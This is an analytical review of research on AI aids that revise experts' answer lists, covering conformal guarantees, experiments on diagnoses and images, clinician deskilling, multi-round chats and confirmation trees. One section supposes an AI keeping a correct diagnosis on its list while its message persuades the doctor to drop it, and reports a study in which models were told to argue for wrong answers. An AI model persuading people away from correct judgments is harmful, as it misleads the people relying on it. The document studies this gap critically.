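The offline guarantee also lapses when new cases stop resembling the old ones, and the collaboration itself can cause this. One such cause, which Noorani and colleagues call Human-to-AI Adaptation, is that people gradually change how they make their lists in response to what the AI does. A doctor might learn which patients the AI judges well and adjust her lists to be as useful to it as possible, proposing more diagnoses for some patients and fewer for others. The cut-offs were set using her earlier lists, so the guarantee would no longer cover her new ones.

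The online version makes no assumption about where cases or lists come from. The AI receives a case and the human's list, returns a final list, and then learns the true label. It then moves one of the cut-offs, by an amount that depends on a step size η:

- If the human's list contained the truth, b rises by η(1 − ε) when the AI removed it and falls by ηε when the AI kept it.
- If the human's list missed the truth, a rises by η(1 − δ) when the AI failed to add it and falls by ηδ when the AI added it.

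With η = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, b rises by 0.0475 after each loss and falls by 0.0025 after each success. One loss therefore cancels 19 successes, and b stops drifting when the AI spoils one correct list in 20. After N₁ cases in which the human's list contained the truth, and with scores between 0 and 1, the measured harm rate satisfies

|harm rate − ε| ≤ (1 + η max(ε, 1 − ε)) / (η N₁)

For 1,000 such cases the right-hand side is 1.0475/50, or about 0.021, so the harm rate must lie between 2.9% and 7.1%.

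The proof relies on the cut-off b staying within a range only slightly longer than 1. When b is above 1, the AI cannot remove a true label, because no score exceeds 1, so b can only fall. When b is below 0, the AI removes every true label, so b can only rise. Each loss beyond the expected number raises b by a net 0.05, so about 21 excess losses would move b across the whole range. In 1,000 cases the expected number is 50, so the AI can remove the true label from at most 70 correct lists, regardless of the cases or what the human does.

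By the same reasoning, the AI must spoil at least 30 of the 1,000 lists, because b keeps falling while losses are rarer than ε. If the AI has removed nothing important for months, it will remove more options from the doctor's lists. This is in tension with the argument from trust. A designer could stop b from falling below some fixed value, but the lists would then be longer.

The bound covers only a long-run average, and losses can come in runs. After many easy cases, b might have dropped to 0.1. If a new disease then appeared that the doctor recognised each time but the model gave almost no probability, the AI would remove it from her list for the first 19 patients, before b rose far enough to keep it. A larger η would shorten the run and tighten the bound. At η = 0.5 the margin after 1,000 cases is only 0.3 percentage points, but each loss raises b by 0.475, almost half the scale, so similar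 patients could receive lists of very different lengths.

The bound is much weaker for recovery. An expert with 95% coverage misses the truth in about 53 cases for every 1,000 in which her list contains it. With δ = 0.30 and η = 0.05, the margin after 53 cases is 39 percentage points, so the bound guarantees a recovery rate of only 31%.

The online version must also receive the true label for each case before the next one arrives. That is realistic for forecasts whose outcomes are soon known, but in a clinic, a diagnosis may take weeks to confirm, and some are never confirmed. The errors that are most important to count are also the most likely to go unrecorded. For example, if the AI removes embolism from a list and nobody orders a scan, the clinic may record pneumonia as the true diagnosis. If pneumonia was on both lists, the algorithm then counts a success and lowers b, which makes it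 more likely to remove embolism from the next patient's list.

### Photographs labelled by a crowd

Noorani and colleagues tested CUP on images, diagnoses and numerical forecasts. For the images, they used the VGG19 classifier and the noisy photographs of ImageNet16H, including those at the highest noise level, which Straitouri and colleagues had left out. Each participant in that dataset had given one label per photograph, so the researchers made each human list by pooling several people's answers to the same photograph and taking the one or two most common labels. They compared the revised lists with the human lists and with the classifier's ordinary prediction sets, which they set to about the same coverage so that only length would differ.

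| Photographs and human list | Human list alone | Revised list | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest noise, one label | 72.5%, 1.00 label | 88.2%, 1.36 labels | 88.3%, 1.48 labels |
| Highest noise, two labels | 80.1%, 2.00 | 90.2%, 1.49 | 90.7%, 1.65 |
| Second-lowest noise, one label | 92.6%, 1.00 | 97.6%, 1.43 | 97.6%, 2.27 |
| Second-lowest noise, two labels | 96.1%, 2.00 | 98.3%, 1.77 | 98.3%, 2.10 |

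Each cell gives coverage and average length over ten random splits of the data. In every row, the revised list has higher coverage than the human's and fewer labels than the list from the classifier alone. When the human list has two labels, the revised list is also shorter than the human's. For the clearer photographs, however, the drop from 2.00 to 1.77 is uncertain because the average length varied between splits (a standard deviation of 0.44). This variation may arise because the crowd missed the true label in fewer than 4% of those photographs, which left few cases for setting *a*.

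The harm limit was 5% for the noisiest photographs and 1% for the clearer ones. The paper also gives values of δ, 0.70 and 0.80, but these cannot be δ as the requirement defines it. If δ were 0.70, the AI would have to recover only 30% of missed labels, and the two-label lists at the highest noise would have a coverage of about

0.801 × 0.95 + 0.199 × 0.30 = 82%

The measured coverage was 90.2%. A recovery rate of 70% gives

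0.801 × 0.95 + 0.199 × 0.70 = 90.0%

so the printed values are recovery rates, 1 − δ. The other three rows fit in the same way. The proof of the theorem uses δ in this sense as well, while the crime-rate results have the correct heading, 1 − δ. The slip leaves the results intact, but a designer who copied δ = 0.70 into the algorithm would get an aid that recovered less than half as many missed labels as the one in the experiment.

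The "human" in these tests is also more accurate than most people. At the second-lowest noise level, individuals working alone were right 86% of the time in the analysis by Straitouri and colleagues, while the crowd's most common label was right 92.6% of the time. Lists from single people would give the AI more mistakes to correct but less information to work with, and the experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger.

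### Diagnoses from a rule-based program

The medical test used DDXPlus, a set of synthetic patient records generated by a medical knowledge base and a rule-based diagnostic program. Each record gives a patient's age, sex, symptoms and history, the underlying condition, and a ranked list of possible diagnoses. Noorani and colleagues used the top one or two diagnoses from that list as the human's proposal. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its stronger successor GPT-5 served as the AI.

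| Model and human list | Human list alone | Revised list | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one diagnosis | 71%, 1.00 | 90%, 2.84 | 88%, 4.64 |
| GPT-4o, two diagnoses | 87%, 1.95 | 93%, 3.14 | 90%, 9.12 |
| GPT-5, one diagnosis | 71%, 1.00 | 91%, 1.59 | 91%, 1.76 |
| GPT-5, two diagnoses | 87%, 1.95 | 93%, 1.65 | 93%, 1.95 |

The harm limits here were 1% or 2%. With GPT-5, two-diagnosis lists became shorter and more likely to contain the correct diagnosis. With GPT-4o, they grew by more than half, because a weak model has to add many wrong diagnoses for each right one it recovers. GPT-4o benefited far more from the human list than GPT-5 did. In one of the additional settings, GPT-4o alone needed 22.4 diagnoses to reach 93% coverage, while the revised list reached 94% with 3.7.

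In the October 2025 version of the paper, an appendix repeats the GPT-5 figures but labels them GPT-5-mini, so it is unclear which model produced them. That version's abstract claims "higher coverage and smaller set sizes" than either the human or the AI alone, but the GPT-4o lists were longer than the human's. For the 2026 conference, Noorani and colleagues instead claimed better trade-offs between coverage and efficiency, which fits the results more closely.

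A rule-based system, not a doctor, produced these lists of proposed diagnoses, and the same system generated the patients. The lists may therefore reflect information about how the patients became ill that no real doctor could have. This probably makes them unusually informative, so the gain over the AI alone may be larger than it would be with a real doctor's lists.

### Intervals for crime rates

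When the answer is a number, the human proposes an interval instead of a list. The third test used census and police data to predict the rate of violent crime in each of a set of American communities. A neural network estimates a low and a high value between which the rate should usually fall. The non-conformity score of a candidate rate is its distance outside that band, and is negative if the rate lies within it. CUP uses two such bands, one for rates inside the human's interval and one for rates outside it, and widens or narrows them with the cut-offs b and a.

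Suppose an expert forecasts a rate between 0.60 and 0.80. After calibration, the AI keeps any rates the expert proposed that fall between 0.10 and 0.65, and adds any other rates between 0.20 and 0.50. The final set therefore contains 0.60 to 0.65, which is a quarter of the expert's interval, and 0.20 to 0.50, which the AI added.

The researchers simulated two experts by taking the true crime rate, adding random noise and drawing an interval around the result. The first expert's intervals contained the true rate 76.0% of the time and the second's 87.2%.

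| Expert | Harm limit, recovery rate | Expert alone | Revised set | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10%, 70% | 76.0%, width 0.581 | 86.2%, 0.380 | 86.2%, 0.394 |
| First | 15%, 70% | 76.0%, 0.581 | 82.5%, 0.326 | 82.5%, 0.337 |
| Second | 5%, 90% | 87.2%, 0.618 | 94.8%, 0.528 | 94.8%, 0.608 |
| Second | 5%, 95% | 87.2%, 0.618 | 95.3%, 0.558 | 95.3%, 0.588 |

The AI's sets were about 3% or 4% narrower with the first expert's help than without it, and 5% to 13% narrower with the second's. Both gains are small considering that the simulated experts started from the correct answer. Their errors were random noise, unrelated to the model's. Real forecasters' errors often have the same causes as a model's, such as an unusual town that misleads both, so a real expert with the same coverage might help less.

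In all three tests, the researchers also chose the harm limits and recovery rates, and they present the results as evidence that a designer can tune these values to beat both baselines. Nobody made decisions using the final lists, so the coverage figures don't measure how often a person would have picked the right answer.

### Changing noise, habits and patients

To test the online version, Noorani and colleagues ordered the cases so that the data changed along the way. In one run, the photographs went from very noisy to clearer. In another, the human lists went from two labels to three, as they might if people became more cautious. In a third, they set the classifier's cut-offs using some kinds of object, such as dogs and cats, and tested it on photographs of others, such as birds. The synthetic patients went from young to old, and the communities were ordered by the share of residents belonging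 to one racial group.

Each time, the online version's harm and recovery rates stayed close to their targets, while with fixed cut-offs from the early or separate data, the rates drifted away and did not return. The bound on the harm rate already guarantees that the online version stays close to its targets in the long run, so the more informative finding is that the lists stayed shorter than the AI's own at the same coverage.

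The researchers use the change from two labels to three as an example of Human-to-AI Adaptation. They made the change themselves and chose when it happened, so the test shows how CUP responds to a new habit but not what habits people would form. The test also changes lists only between cases. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* describes offline calibration as infeasible when the AI intervenes several times within one case.

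### A harm rate that stays on target while the doctor gets worse

CUP's online guarantee holds even if people come to rely on the AI and lose their skill, so meeting it doesn't show that they have kept that skill. The harm rate counts only cases in which the human's list contained the truth, so it can stay at 5% while such cases become rarer.

Suppose a doctor sees 1,000 patients a year with an AI that removes 5% of the correct diagnoses she lists and recovers 70% of those she misses. In the first year, her list includes the correct diagnosis for 900 patients. She then grows used to the AI adding the diagnoses she misses.

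| Truth on the doctor's list | AI removes it | AI recovers it | Truth on the final list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 45 | 70 | 925 |
| 800 | 40 | 140 | 900 |
| 700 | 35 | 210 | 875 |

Both requirements hold in every row, but by the last row the doctor and the AI together find the correct diagnosis for fewer patients than the doctor originally did alone. This happens even though the number of correct lists the AI makes wrong falls and the number of missed diagnoses it recovers triples.

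Whether the AI has harmed those patients again depends on what "otherwise" refers to. CUP compares the final list with the one the doctor wrote today. Suppose we instead compare the final list with the one she would have written if the clinic had never bought the aid, and assume that she would have kept her skill. Then at least 25 of the 1,000 patients in the last row are worse off. Coverage preservation cannot detect this harm, because the correct diagnoses she would have listed without the aid were already missing from the list she wrote today.

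### Colonoscopies before and after AI

Evidence that relying on AI can erode skill comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Doctors use it to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems help by marking suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined the records of four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. After that, the centres used the AI on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction (795 patients) and the three months after (648 patients). The 19 doctors were experienced and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

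Before they had the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, on days without it, they did so in 22.4%, a fall of 6.0 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. The paper cites a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, which found that AI raised detection by 8.1 points while in use. If both effects held in a clinic that used AI for half of its patients, the losses on the other half would cancel about three quarters of the gains.

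The comparison was not randomised, however. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill, and it lists three other possible explanations for the result: a trend already under way, a change in the kind of patients, or the season, since the first period fell mainly in autumn and the second in winter. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. No centre went without AI over the same months, so the study cannot rule out a trend or a seasonal effect.

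The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after). If the doctors did become less thorough, they may have missed mainly less dangerous growths, although advanced adenomas were too rare for the study to detect a modest fall.

Newer evidence suggests the opposite. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that does not require laboratory analysis.

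| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors but not between their patients. With that adjustment, the inexperienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as at the start. The experienced doctors, who are more similar to those in Poland, had 7% lower odds, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. That interval is compatible with a modest loss of skill, but a loss as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a separate study by Okumura and others, likewise calls the findings "a reassuring signal".

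Another difference between the two designs could reconcile their results. The Polish doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. People may look less carefully when they expect to have the AI back soon, and recover the habit of looking carefully once it is gone for good. A doctor using CUP is more like the Polish group, because the AI revises every list she writes. But she has to commit to her own list before seeing the AI's output, and this regular practice may protect her skill better than a system that marks the screen while she looks.

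A clinic using CUP could at least watch for the problem by tracking how often the human lists contain the true diagnosis, since it already records every list and needs the true labels for calibration. It could also set a minimum for that share alongside the two existing requirements. A fall in the share would be hard to interpret. The doctor might have lost skill, or she might be leaving out diagnoses she could still name because she expects the AI to add them. Only a loss of skill would hurt her patients when the system was down. To tell the two apart, the clinic would need her to diagnose some cases knowing that the AI won't add to her list.

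## Conversations of several rounds

CUP revises a person's list once, but people who consult a chatbot usually go back and forth with it. For example, a doctor might propose two diagnoses, read the reply, drop one, ask a question and get a new list. Noorani and colleagues extended their framework to such exchanges in *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, which they released in February 2026 and presented at ICML that year.

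Cut-offs set from old records no longer work in a conversation, because the doctor writes her second list after reading the AI's first one. Suppose her first list includes embolism. She proposes it again if a lenient cut-off keeps it on the AI's list, but drops it if a strict cut-off removes it. Records collected with the lenient cut-off can't show what she would have proposed under the strict one. The researchers therefore adjust the cut-offs as cases come in instead of calibrating them offline.

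### Three ways of having had the answer

Problems arrive one at a time. In each round r, the human gives a list H(r) and a written message, and the AI replies with its own list C(r) and a message. The human decides when to stop. The true answer then becomes known before the next problem begins.

In a single round, harm means that the truth was in H and is missing from C. With several human lists, it is less clear when the human "had" the answer, so the researchers let the user of the system define this with a rule. They give three examples of when the AI's list in round r must contain the truth:

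- H(r) contains it, so the human holds it now.
- H(r) and H(r − 1) both contain it, so she has held it twice running.
- At least one list up to round r contains it, so she has proposed it at some time.

Suppose the patient has an embolism, and the doctor lists it in rounds 1 and 2 but drops it in round 3. The AI leaves embolism off its list in just one of the three rounds.

| AI leaves embolism out in | Holds it now | Held it twice running | Proposed it at any time |
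|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | harm | no harm | harm |
| Round 2 | harm | harm | harm |
| Round 3 | no harm | no harm | harm |

In round 1 the doctor has named embolism only once, so a rule that requires her to insist on it does not apply yet. In round 3 she has given up that diagnosis, and only the last rule still protects it. That rule suits people who waver, but it makes the lists longer because the AI must keep more labels.

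Both studies used the "holds it now" rule for harm. For complementarity, they required the AI to supply the truth in the last round if the human's latest list lacked it.

The AI can't know which round will be the last, so it treats every round as if it were. This works only if later events never count against the AI in an earlier round. If a rule protected every diagnosis the doctor named anywhere in the conversation, the AI would be at fault in round 1 for omitting a diagnosis she first named in round 3. The researchers mention a rule about whether the human ever included a label "across the entire dialogue". Read literally, that rule has this defect, but the three rules in the table do not.

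### The error and the two cut-offs

Let R(r) be 1 if the harm rule applies to the true answer y in round r, and 0 if it does not. The harm error for one problem is

E = max over all rounds r of R(r) × 1[y ∉ C(r)]

A problem counts as at most one harm, however many rounds it takes, and a single omission is enough to cause it. Longer conversations therefore give the AI more chances to leave out a protected answer. If it had an independent 5% chance of doing so in each of six rounds, 26% of conversations would contain a harm. To keep the rate at 5% per problem, the AI has to prune fewer answers in each round.

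The AI builds its list much as before:

C(r) = {y : s(y) ≤ τ × R_harm(y, r) + λ × R_comp(y, r)}

Here s(y) is one minus the model's probability for y, given the conversation so far. The cut-off τ applies to answers that the harm rule protects, and the cut-off λ applies to answers that the complementarity rule requires the AI to supply. Both stay fixed during a conversation.

The user has to choose a harm rule and a complementarity rule that leave no gaps and don't overlap. If the harm rule covers only diagnoses she held in two consecutive rounds, and the complementarity rule covers only those missing from her latest list, a diagnosis she has just named for the first time falls under neither. Its cut-off is zero, so the AI removes it unless the model gives it a probability of 1. If the harm rule instead covers any diagnosis she has ever proposed, one that she named and then dropped falls under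 both rules. The two cut-offs are added together, so the AI keeps that diagnosis more readily than one she still believes in.

Once the true answer to a problem is known, the algorithm changes both cut-offs by an amount that depends on a step size η:

- new τ = max{0, τ + η(E_harm − ε)}
- new λ = max{0, λ + η(E_comp − δ)}

If both start at zero, then after T problems

(number of problems with a harm error) / T ≤ ε + (1 + η) / (ηT)

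and the same holds for complementarity errors with δ in place of ε. Like CUP's online guarantee, this holds whatever the human does and however poor the model is.

As in CUP, the proof relies on the cut-off τ having an upper limit. Once τ reaches 1, the AI can't omit a protected answer, so τ never rises above 1 + η. The number of harms can therefore exceed εT by at most (1 + η)/η, which is 21 when η = 0.05.

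Many of those allowed harms fall on the first users, because at τ = 0 the AI strikes out nearly everything they propose, and it takes about 20 harms to bring τ close to 1. If a designer started τ at 1 instead, the same proof would allow one extra harm rather than 21, but the first users would get long lists.

### A limit averaged over all problems

This harm rate is calculated over all T problems, while the rate in the single-round bound is calculated only over those in which the human's list contained the truth. The two rates can differ greatly for people who are often wrong.

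| Share of problems in which the human had the answer | Share of those answers the AI may omit under a 5% limit |
|---|---|
| 80% | 6.3% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 30% | 16.7% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 5% | 100% |

The limit that Straitouri and colleagues place on harm has the same weakness. It gets worse over time because the update also lowers τ after problems in which the human never had the right answer and no harm was possible. With η and ε both at 0.05, 100 such problems lower τ by 0.25. The AI is then much more likely to remove the right answer when the human does propose it.

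Complementarity errors are averaged in the same way, so a loose limit can require nothing of the AI. If people miss the correct answer in 40% of problems, an AI that never supplies it still meets a limit of δ = 0.5.

A designer could fix the harm limit by changing τ only after problems in which the harm rule applied at least once. The proof still works if T is replaced by the number of those problems.

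### A language model in the role of the physician

The researchers first tested the method on conversations between two language models. The cases came from DDXPlus, the synthetic patient records they had used for CUP. GPT-4o-mini played a physician who saw the patient's age, sex and first symptoms. DeepSeek-Chat was the aid and saw other clinical findings, but was not supposed to see age or sex. The physician always named exactly two diagnoses, and a conversation could last up to six rounds.

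Both error rates settled near their targets. When the researchers allowed more harm errors, the simulated physician more often abandoned a correct first guess. When they allowed fewer complementarity errors, it more often found a diagnosis it had missed at first.

The researchers conclude that the two requirements are the "fundamental levers" of collaboration, but their instructions to the simulated physician account for much of this result. The prompt included the order "DO NOT stubbornly repeat your previous answer". It also told the physician that the AI had findings the physician could not see and probably had evidence for any unexpected suggestion. The physician could stop only if its likely diagnosis was on the AI's list and the list was reasonably short. So if the AI omitted a correct diagnosis, the physician had to keep talking under repeated pressure to reconsider, while a physician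 with a wrong diagnosis could stop as soon as the AI listed it.

Language models may be poor stand-ins for people even with neutral instructions. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 real participants on 165 tasks in which a user works with an AI agent. The simulated users were too cooperative, so the agents succeeded more often with them than with real users. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria and found that simulated users also failed in different ways from real ones. An overly cooperative simulated physician would follow the AI's list more readily than a real doctor, which would exaggerate both the harm when the list omits the correct answer and the benefit when the list includes it.

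### Counting shapes with an AI

In the second study, fifty people recruited online completed 20 trials each, 1,000 in total. In each trial, the participant saw a cluttered picture for one second and guessed how many triangles, squares or stars it contained, giving a range of three consecutive numbers such as 21 to 23. A Gemini model received the same picture covered in heavy speckled noise, and the algorithm turned the model's probabilities into a range that appeared on the participant's screen. The participant saw the picture again for half a second and gave a new range. The AI then updated its range, and the participant gave a final one. After every trial, the screen showed the true count.

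The researchers ran three versions of the algorithm with different limits.

| Setting | Limit on harm errors | Limit on complementarity errors |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 50% |
| C | 5% | 70% |

Participants took part one at a time so that each setting's cut-offs could carry over from one participant to the next. The main text describes the assignment to settings as random, but the appendix describes a rota that assigned people in turn as they arrived. The rota should be nearly as fair as random assignment, since participants did not know which setting they would get. Each setting had 16 or 17 participants, or 320 or 340 trials.

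The researchers report that the error rates settled at their targets in all three settings. A complementarity error can occur only when the human's latest range misses the true count. For the rate in setting C to reach 70%, people's second ranges must have missed the true count in at least about 70% of trials. It is therefore plausible that people could have the answer in only 30% of problems, as in the calculation above.

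### Omitted answers and abandoned ones

To see whether the AI's range affected people's answers, the researchers compared trials with and without AI errors in the same setting.

| | No AI error | AI error |
|---|---|---|
| Setting A: people who began with the true count and lost it | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Setting B: people who began without the true count and found it | 35.8% | 6.4% |

In the first row, an AI error means the AI's range left out the true count in a round when the person's range contained it. In the second row, it means the AI failed to supply the true count in the last round.

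These gaps are large, but nobody randomised which trials had AI errors. The AI probably left out the true count most often on pictures that were hard to read, such as crowded ones, which are hard for people too. Someone whose first range contained the right number by luck would often have moved away from it after a second look, whatever the AI showed. The AI would also tend to include the true count on easy pictures, where a second look alone might have been enough to correct a wrong first range.

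The comparison also makes harm errors look less damaging than they are. The AI has another chance to omit the true count only if the person keeps it in her second range, so trials with errors include more people who kept it.

The 35.3% also rests on very few trials. A harm rate of 5% in 340 trials means 17 harm errors, and 6 out of 17 is 35.3%, so the figure probably represents six abandoned answers. The 95% confidence interval for 6 out of 17 runs from 14% to 62%, and it would be wider if it accounted for the same people contributing several trials. People probably abandoned correct answers more often after a harm error, but it is unclear how much more often.

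Comparing whole settings avoids the problem of harder pictures, because participants were assigned to the limits at random. Settings A and B differed only in the harm limit, and participants in B abandoned correct answers more often. A and C differed only in the complementarity limit, and participants in A recovered missed answers more often. This is better evidence that the limits on the AI's ranges affect people's final answers. Still, each setting had only 16 or 17 participants, and the paper's text reports the differences without confidence intervals.

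The feedback after every trial may have reduced the difference between A and B. Participants in B saw the AI's range miss the true count more often, and people in the experiments by Jones and colleagues became much harder to mislead once they learned that an AI had misled them. A loose harm limit could do more damage in clinics where it takes a long time to learn the right answer.

The requirement that every range contain exactly three numbers probably increased the losses. The researchers imposed it so that people couldn't raise their accuracy by giving wider ranges. But it also forced a participant who adopted one of the AI's numbers to give up one of her own. If she could have chosen the width, she might have kept both. The simulated physician faced the same trade-off, because it always had to name exactly two diagnoses.

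No participant gave repeated guesses without the AI. The study can therefore show that a looser limit led people to abandon more answers than a stricter one, but not how many correct answers they would have kept on their own. The 5.1% who lost the true count without a harm error may have lost it just because they looked again. About two thirds of the people who saw a harm error kept the right answer even though the AI's range omitted it.

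### Keeping the label while arguing against it

The guarantee covers the AI's lists but not its written messages. Treating the messages as a black box lets the method work with any chatbot but leaves a large gap in the protection.

Suppose the patient has an embolism and the doctor lists it in round 1. The AI keeps embolism on its list, but argues in its message that the patient's symptoms are typical of pneumonia and that a scan would be a waste of time. This persuades the doctor to drop embolism in round 2, the last round, even though the AI's list still contains it.

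Under the rules in both studies, this conversation has no errors. In round 1, the doctor and the AI both listed the true diagnosis, embolism. In round 2, the doctor no longer listed it, so the complementarity rule applied instead of the harm rule, and the AI met it by listing embolism. The algorithm therefore counts round 2 as a successful recovery and lowers both cut-offs, although the AI had talked the doctor out of that diagnosis.

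Choosing "proposed it at any time" would not help, because embolism was on the AI's list in every round. The researchers also could not count abandoned answers as errors and keep the same guarantee, because their proof needs a cut-off τ high enough to make errors impossible. Raising τ to 1 stops the AI from omitting a protected answer, but no value of τ stops its messages from persuading a person to abandon that answer.

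In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) measured how much chat alone can change people's answers. They paid people for correct answers to ten two-choice quiz questions. Some people worked alone, while others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. A second study used DeepSeek v3 instead of Claude.

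| | Right alone | Right when the AI argued for the wrong answer | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 55.1% | 15.1 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 57.8% | 17.5 |

Since harm is at least as large as the fall in accuracy, the conversations must have turned more than a fifth of the answers that people would have got right alone into wrong ones. Yet the correct answer was always one of the two options, so if those options had been the AI's list, its coverage would have been 100%.

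The researchers had told the models to mislead people, so these figures do not estimate how often an ordinary assistant talks someone out of a right answer. People also became more resistant during the quiz; their compliance with Claude's arguments for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points with each question. Even so, the experiment shows that a person can give up a correct answer while it is still among the options.

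Liu and colleagues also found that Claude was more persuasive than people who were paid to persuade, and they linked part of this advantage to its greater use of absolute words such as "completely" and "totally". They are cautious about the link because they counted words without considering how the models used them. But it suggests a problem for any system that expresses uncertainty only through a list, because an assistant could show the doctor five possible diagnoses and still write about one of them as if it were certain.

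Neither study by Noorani and colleagues tests this. Participants in the shape-counting study saw the AI's range but had no written conversation with it. The simulated study allowed messages but varied only the error limits, so it does not separate the effect of the messages from that of the lists.

The lay summary of *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* on the ICML website warns that "an AI can talk someone out of a correct answer" and describes the first rule as a ban on pushing people to abandon correct judgments. This describes the goal well, but the algorithm enforces a narrower requirement. To get closer to the goal, a designer would have to check the messages separately, for example by having a second system flag any message that argues against an answer the human proposed. This check would have no comparable guarantee, and it would sometimes block good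 arguments against wrong answers.

The researchers acknowledge that their method requires a well-structured set of candidate answers, such as a list of diseases or a range of whole numbers, and suggest that open-ended answers may need another way of expressing uncertainty. Many conversations with chatbots are about a treatment plan, a legal argument or a piece of code. A doctor and an AI could word the same plan differently, or agree on most of it and differ on one dose. Before counting a harm, the system would need a way to decide whether the doctor's plan was right and whether the AI's version had preserved it.

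## A second human instead of advice

AI advice can lead a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis only if she sees the advice. *Beyond AI advice* tests a procedure, called the hybrid confirmation tree, that hides the AI's answer from her. The doctor and the AI judge the same case separately, and if they agree, the clinic accepts their answer. If they disagree, a second doctor, who also doesn't see the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

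Suppose a question has two possible answers, doctors are right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. A second doctor breaks the tie when the first doctor and the AI disagree. Over 1,000 cases, the first doctor and the AI are both right in 560. The first doctor is right and the AI wrong in another 140, and the second doctor sides with the first in 98 of these. The AI is right and the first doctor wrong in 240, and the second doctor sides with the AI in 168 of these. The final answer is right in 826 cases, more than either the first doctor or the AI alone, but in 42 cases it replaces the first doctor's correct answer with a wrong one.

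The researchers simulated the tree using ten existing datasets containing 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people. Dermatologists had judged skin lesions, endoscopists had classified growths in colonoscopy videos, and lay people had judged product reviews, news headlines, possible deepfakes and the chance that an offender would be rearrested. The AIs were right in 52% to 87% of cases. For each case, they took every pair of people who had answered without AI, treated one as the first judge and the other as the tiebreaker, and counted how often the tree was right. They compared this accuracy with that of people who had received the AI's advice.

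The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, although the 95% interval included zero in four of them. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (3.73 to 5.27). When the AI also explained its advice, the tree did better in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in three. All three came from a study of fake hotel reviews, which people working alone could barely tell from real ones.

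However, no one made their judgments as part of an actual tree. The first judge might be less careful knowing that a colleague will step in, and the tiebreaker might be more careful knowing that the case is disputed.

### Twice the gains and more than twice the losses

When two judges disagree about a question with two answers, exactly one is right. (Where people or AIs could answer "uncertain", the researchers counted that as wrong.) The AI disagreed with the human and was right in 21% of cases. Advised people adopted its answer in 34% of these, while tiebreakers agreed with it in 71%. The AI disagreed and was wrong in another 13% of cases. In these cases, advised people kept their correct answer 80% of the time, but tiebreakers rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time.

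The table turns these percentages into cases per 1,000. It is arithmetic on rounded model estimates, so the figures are approximate.

| | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Right in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0 | 0 | 690 |
| Person with AI advice | 26 | 71 | 735 |
| Confirmation tree | 69 | 149 | 770 |
| AI alone | 130 | 210 | 770 |

Advice turns about 4% of the 690 answers that people would have got right alone into wrong ones, and the tree turns 10% of them wrong. A clinic that allowed an aid to reverse at most 5% of correct judgments would have to choose advice over the tree, even though the tree is more accurate. The compulsory lists produced a similar conflict between accuracy and harm.

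The researchers say advice does worse because people are poor at telling right advice from wrong and follow too little of it. They measure the first problem with d′, which compares how often people follow right and wrong advice and is 0 when they can't tell the two apart. The rates above give a d′ of 0.43 for advised people, and the same calculation gives 0.48 for tiebreakers, which is only slightly better. The tree's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from tiebreakers siding with the AI more often, which raises both the gains and the losses.

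The tiebreakers' results also show that people and AIs tend to find the same cases difficult. If their errors were unrelated, a tiebreaker would be right equally often in both kinds of dispute, instead of 71% of the time in one and 47% in the other. A doctor who judges a misleading case correctly may be overruled because it misled her colleague in the same way as the AI. In a companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) calculate that when people's answers closely match one another's and the AI's, the tree can't beat both the AI alone and a vote of three humans. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that current models' errors don't naturally follow the pattern that would let teams forecast better than their members, and that prompting the models to err differently helped little.

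### The case for average accuracy

A patient who doesn't yet know whether his doctor will be right should prefer the tree, because on the figures above his chance of a wrong answer is 23% with the tree and 26.5% with advice. A patient whose doctor's correct diagnosis was overruled is no sicker than one whose doctor's mistake went uncorrected. Choosing advice over the tree would protect 43 patients in every 1,000 from having a correct diagnosis overruled, but would leave 78 others with a mistake that the tree would have corrected.

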